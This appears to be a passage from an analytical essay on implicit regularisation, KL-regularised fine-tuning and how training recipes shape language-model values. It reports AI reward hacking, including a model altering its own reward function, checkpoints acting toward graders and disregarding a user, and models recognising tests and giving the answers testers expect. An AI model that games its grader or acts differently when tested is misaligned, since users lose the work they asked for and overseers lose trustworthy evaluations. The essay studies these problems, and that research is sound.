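Early stopping and the penalty give similar results when λ = 1/(αk). For example, ten steps of size 0.1 correspond to λ = 1. When s is 0.1, the model learns 9.6% of the solution with early stopping and 9.1% with the penalty. When s is 1, it learns 65% and 50%. Ali and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times as large with early stopping as with the penalty. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general method for linking optimisers to penalties.

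For an exact match, each direction needs its own penalty:

λₛ = s / ((1 − αs)⁻ᵏ − 1)

In the example this is 0.54 where s is 1 and 0.95 where s is 0.1. The exact penalty is much harder to interpret than a simple preference for small weights, because it depends on the data, the step size and the number of steps, so it describes one particular run. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that early stopping is also equivalent to a penalty on the distance the weights have travelled, which makes the path itself part of the objective.

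### What an exact penalty costs

This approach can fail even for a single artificial neuron. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) studies a neuron that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The neuron is trained on three examples. Two of them fix the first two weights at 5 and −1. The third has inputs (0, γ, γ) and answer 0, where γ is a positive number. Any third weight up to 1 fits this example, so the set of perfect solutions is the same for every γ. Yet gradient descent from zero ends with a third weight of about −0.04 when γ is 1 and about −0.21 when γ is 5.

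A penalty that depends only on the weights would have to score these two end points equally, because training picked a different one each time from the same set. Vardi and Shamir extend the argument to show that such a penalty must give the same score to all weights except all zeros, so it can't explain any choice between them. An approximate description is still possible, since the final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest perfect solution.

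If the penalty can also depend on the data, some penalty always matches the result of gradient descent. Vardi and Shamir give a trivial example that equals 0 for the weights gradient descent reaches on that data and 1 for all others. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same point with a bottle cap, which perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The critic is right that an equivalent objective always exists, but nobody could write down this kind of objective before the training run.

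More useful penalties exist for models between these extremes. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) describes a class of models in which one penalty, determined by the starting weights and the form of the model, predicts where training ends on every dataset. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), the scale of the starting weights determines which penalty matches early stopping in a simple two-layer network. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) studies networks of this kind but acknowledges that researchers don't know how to describe the effect in more complex ones.

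Researchers can also estimate the penalty from a trained model, as Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. If the weights minimise a loss plus a penalty, the slopes of the two cancel, so the slope of the penalty at the end of training is the negative of the slope of the loss. In linear regression with ten weights, the exact penalty for early stopping contains 55 numbers, and one trained model supplies only ten equations. With ten models trained on different datasets, the researchers recovered the penalty that theory predicts. They also fitted a simpler penalty, with ten numbers, to a single model. This penalty differed from the theoretical one, but training to the end with it gave exactly the same weights as stopping early. A penalty that reproduces a trained model is therefore not necessarily the correct account of what training favours.

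The method was less successful with dropout. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a penalty on large weights to MNIST classifiers trained with dropout, then retrained each network from the same starting weights with the penalty in place of dropout. The retrained networks did not match the originals' test performance. Pascanu and colleagues cite similar difficulties in replacing an optimiser's effect with an explicit term.

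### A starting model inside the objective

The formula for the linear model contains the starting weights, w₀. For a language model with seven billion weights, w₀ is seven billion numbers. If the starting weights are random and close to zero, a phrase like "prefer small weights" can nearly replace them. But post-training starts from weights that hold everything the model learned in pretraining, and no short phrase can replace those.

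Developers avoid the problem by referring to the starting model instead of writing it out. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they commonly maximise

average reward − β × KL(model, starting model)

where KL is a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(answer) × exp(reward / β)

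where p₀ is the starting model's probability. Suppose two answers to a moral dilemma earn the same reward, and the starting model gives one of them three times as often as the other. The best policy keeps that ratio. With a starting model that leans the other way, it keeps the opposite ratio. Wherever the reward is indifferent, this objective specifies the starting model's values.

So the critic can have an objective that is both short and complete, and another team with the same checkpoint could use it. But anyone who approves that objective also approves whatever the checkpoint does on questions the reward doesn't settle, and they can find out what it does only by testing it.

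A training signal that changes during the run is harder to write into the objective. Sometimes a simple substitute works, as when training on both distillation examples together replaced alternating between them. The dropout schedule was at least a short list of numbers. But if developers keep updating the reward model during a run, the full objective would have to include every version of it.

### Reward as a statement and as a force

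The critic assumes that values should be stated in an objective, a long-established view in reinforcement learning. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes the related idea that reward is a numerical proxy for the immediate worth of a situation.

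Some simple preferences can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on the present request and the assistant's answer to it. Suppose an assistant receives two similar requests, and people would accept it granting both or refusing both, but not granting one and refusing the other. The two acceptable policies together collect four rewards, one for granting and one for refusing each request. The two unacceptable policies together collect the same four. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, the four rewards add up to twice that maximum. Neither unacceptable policy can exceed the maximum, so both must also reach it, and the reward doesn't distinguish fair treatment from unfair.

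A reward that depends on the history, including the first request, would solve this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* expresses doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning in general, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

Hubinger and colleagues also treat the objective as central, but they don't expect it to be enough. They define outer alignment as a match between the objective and what the programmers intend, which is close to the description claim. A model that searches for actions that serve a goal of its own is inner aligned if that goal matches the objective. Once training ends, what a model does depends only on its internal workings, so an excellent objective doesn't help if the model has learned a different goal.

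Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) and argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and is not a statement of values. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is probably processing trash and cans, not reward, so its habits of recognising and collecting trash grow stronger. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then its decisions depend on trash, so it has no reason to seize the button. Turner concludes that people should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and instead ask how training can produce good cognition.

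Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximising policy apply only to agents that explore every option, and that an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself. Shaping rewards also support this view. Wiewiora's result shows that they can have the same effect as better starting estimates, without expressing any preference about outcomes.

The trash example is less convincing for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about its grader, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner accepts this in a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. But he still argues that most reward hacks are unintended ways of doing a task, not attempts to control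 the reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

That experiment dates from 2024, and the o3 checkpoints look worse for Turner's forecast. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Most of the tests by Højmark and colleagues don't offer that choice, because their graders reward finishing the task or using a certain coding style. In one transcript that comes close, a user asked for an odd number, metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint disregarded the user. The researchers picked this example by hand, but on tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two checkpoints they examined took actions directed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. The researchers can't tell whether such a model seeks approval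 for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

These results count against Turner's forecast more than against the account of reward as a force. On that account, training could turn a model into a reward-seeker if the model already thinks about graders.

A better reply from defenders of stated objectives is that Turner wants to grow good cognition, but people can recognise cognition as good only by some standard, which somebody has to state. In 2026 slides on reward and human psychology, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward: it should supply simple signals for learning, and it should be what an agent ultimately tries to achieve. Developers can meet these demands separately, by stating values in a document and training with whatever signal works.

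### When separate runs agree

None of this would matter much if almost every path led to the same model. The best-known argument that paths matter little comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Mingard and colleagues took randomly drawn networks that fit the training data perfectly and compared how often they compute each function with how often stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches, finds it. The two frequencies correlated very well. Gradient descent is therefore not the main source of a network's preference for simple functions, though the choice of optimiser had smaller effects.

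This result still allows two runs to produce different models. If 60% of the networks that fit some data use syntax and 40% use shared words, an ideal sampler will return both kinds in those proportions, so the odds are predictable even though the outcome of a single run is uncertain. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs could be draws of this sort.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested agreement more directly, also in 2020. They partly trained a network, copied it, and trained the two copies on different random batches. If they made the copies after a short initial period, they could average the two final sets of weights and get a network about as accurate as either. In work that Pascanu and colleagues review, the network likewise jumps between regions of the loss during a brief first stage, then stays in a single region for a much longer one. This suggests that randomness matters mostly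 at the beginning. The BERT runs don't fit this easily, since they all started from the same pretrained weights and still ended in two separate regions.

Research on language models now finds similar regularity in reinforcement learning, though over time within a run rather than between runs. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms. The largest component of the change in weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew in a nearly straight line. By extrapolating from an early stretch of training, the researchers cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

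Whether training converges on the best behaviour can depend on how often the model succeeds at it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used games in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually works but the agent sometimes does better to switch. Training moved the agent's decisions towards the better choice and closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the untrained model's reward and the best possible reward. But when switching was rarely the right choice, training strengthened the habit of using the familiar tool and left the model worse off than before. Soubki and colleagues found the limiting case in their artificial policy, where a trait that appeared in none of the possible answers could neither spread nor decline, however well it would have fitted the reward.

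Direct comparisons of seeds are still scarce and often weak. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), two runs used the same reward but different seeds. One collapsed deeply between steps 130 and 190, while the other reached the highest score in the study. But the better run was also longer, with 310 steps instead of 230.

### From skill to values

Training makes runs similar on whatever the objective measures. The BERT runs scored almost the same on the usual test but very differently on sentences that the training data had barely covered. A model's values matter most in situations that training didn't cover, so similar skill is poor evidence of similar values. The 99% result has the same limitation because it concerns reasoning. Applying only the largest component of the change to a model and measuring its sycophancy would show whether that component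 also changes the model's values.

In large models, as in small networks, data can leave several solutions open, and a signal can be wrong about behaviour that nobody fitted it to. But small networks probably exaggerate how much is lost when developers pass on values in words. The network that failed on a finished distilled image had random weights and nothing else to learn from. A new language model has already learned from pretraining what people mean by honesty, so a short description can pick out the right concept. This may be why a single constitution made three different models so similar in character.

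Apparent agreement is also less trustworthy among language models than among small networks, because a language model can recognise that someone is testing its values, which an image classifier can't do. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and choose the answer they expect testers to want. GPT-5.5 did so when it submitted code in the style the user preferred. Several models could therefore give the same answers and still behave differently elsewhere.

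Lost values can also be harder to notice than lost skill. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate expertly to the red objects instead. A test of its navigation would not detect that it had stopped pursuing doors.

### Three forms of specification

A developer can specify a model's values by giving an objective, by adding the recipe for training on it, or by setting a test that any finished model must pass:

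| Form | What people can check in advance | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Objective alone | Whether it describes what they want | Several solutions score equally well |
| Objective with a recipe | Whether a new run follows the same steps | The next model has a different base, size or optimiser |
| Test for any finished model | Whether the questions and pass marks are right | Situations outside the test, and models that recognise it |

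An objective alone becomes more reliable as developers add situations in which good and bad solutions score differently. Moving the coin around the screen did this for the game-playing agent. Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding situations would work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well in every new situation the grader judges, so broader training doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

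A developer with a recipe needs only the sufficiency claim to hold. But a recipe may determine only how likely each outcome is, as the BERT runs show, so developers need several runs to learn what it usually produces. They don't need a recipe to get exactly the same model again, because they can copy the weights. They need one to build a better model, but by then at least one ingredient has usually changed, which makes the recipe less useful.

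A test can be applied to any model, however it was trained. Its main weakness is that it needs many cases. If a model passes n independent cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show at that confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 passes without a failure, and the result holds only for situations like those in the test. The result may also not hold after further training, since the OLMo-2 branches lost different amounts of refusal when they were trained further. Soubki and colleagues note that a trait's internal representation can shift during training, so a test that measures it at one checkpoint may have to be refitted for the next. If developers train on the test itself, it becomes an objective and has the same gaps as other objectives.

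The training path also affects how likely a model that passes the test is to have the intended values. Suppose that with one training recipe, 10% of runs produce a model with the intended values and 1% produce a model that only appears to have them. Both kinds pass the test, and all other models fail. About one in eleven passing models then lacks the intended values. With another recipe, the two percentages might be reversed, and about ten in eleven passing models would lack them, even with the same test and pass mark. A statement of values can leave out the training recipe, but anyone interpreting the test results needs to know it.
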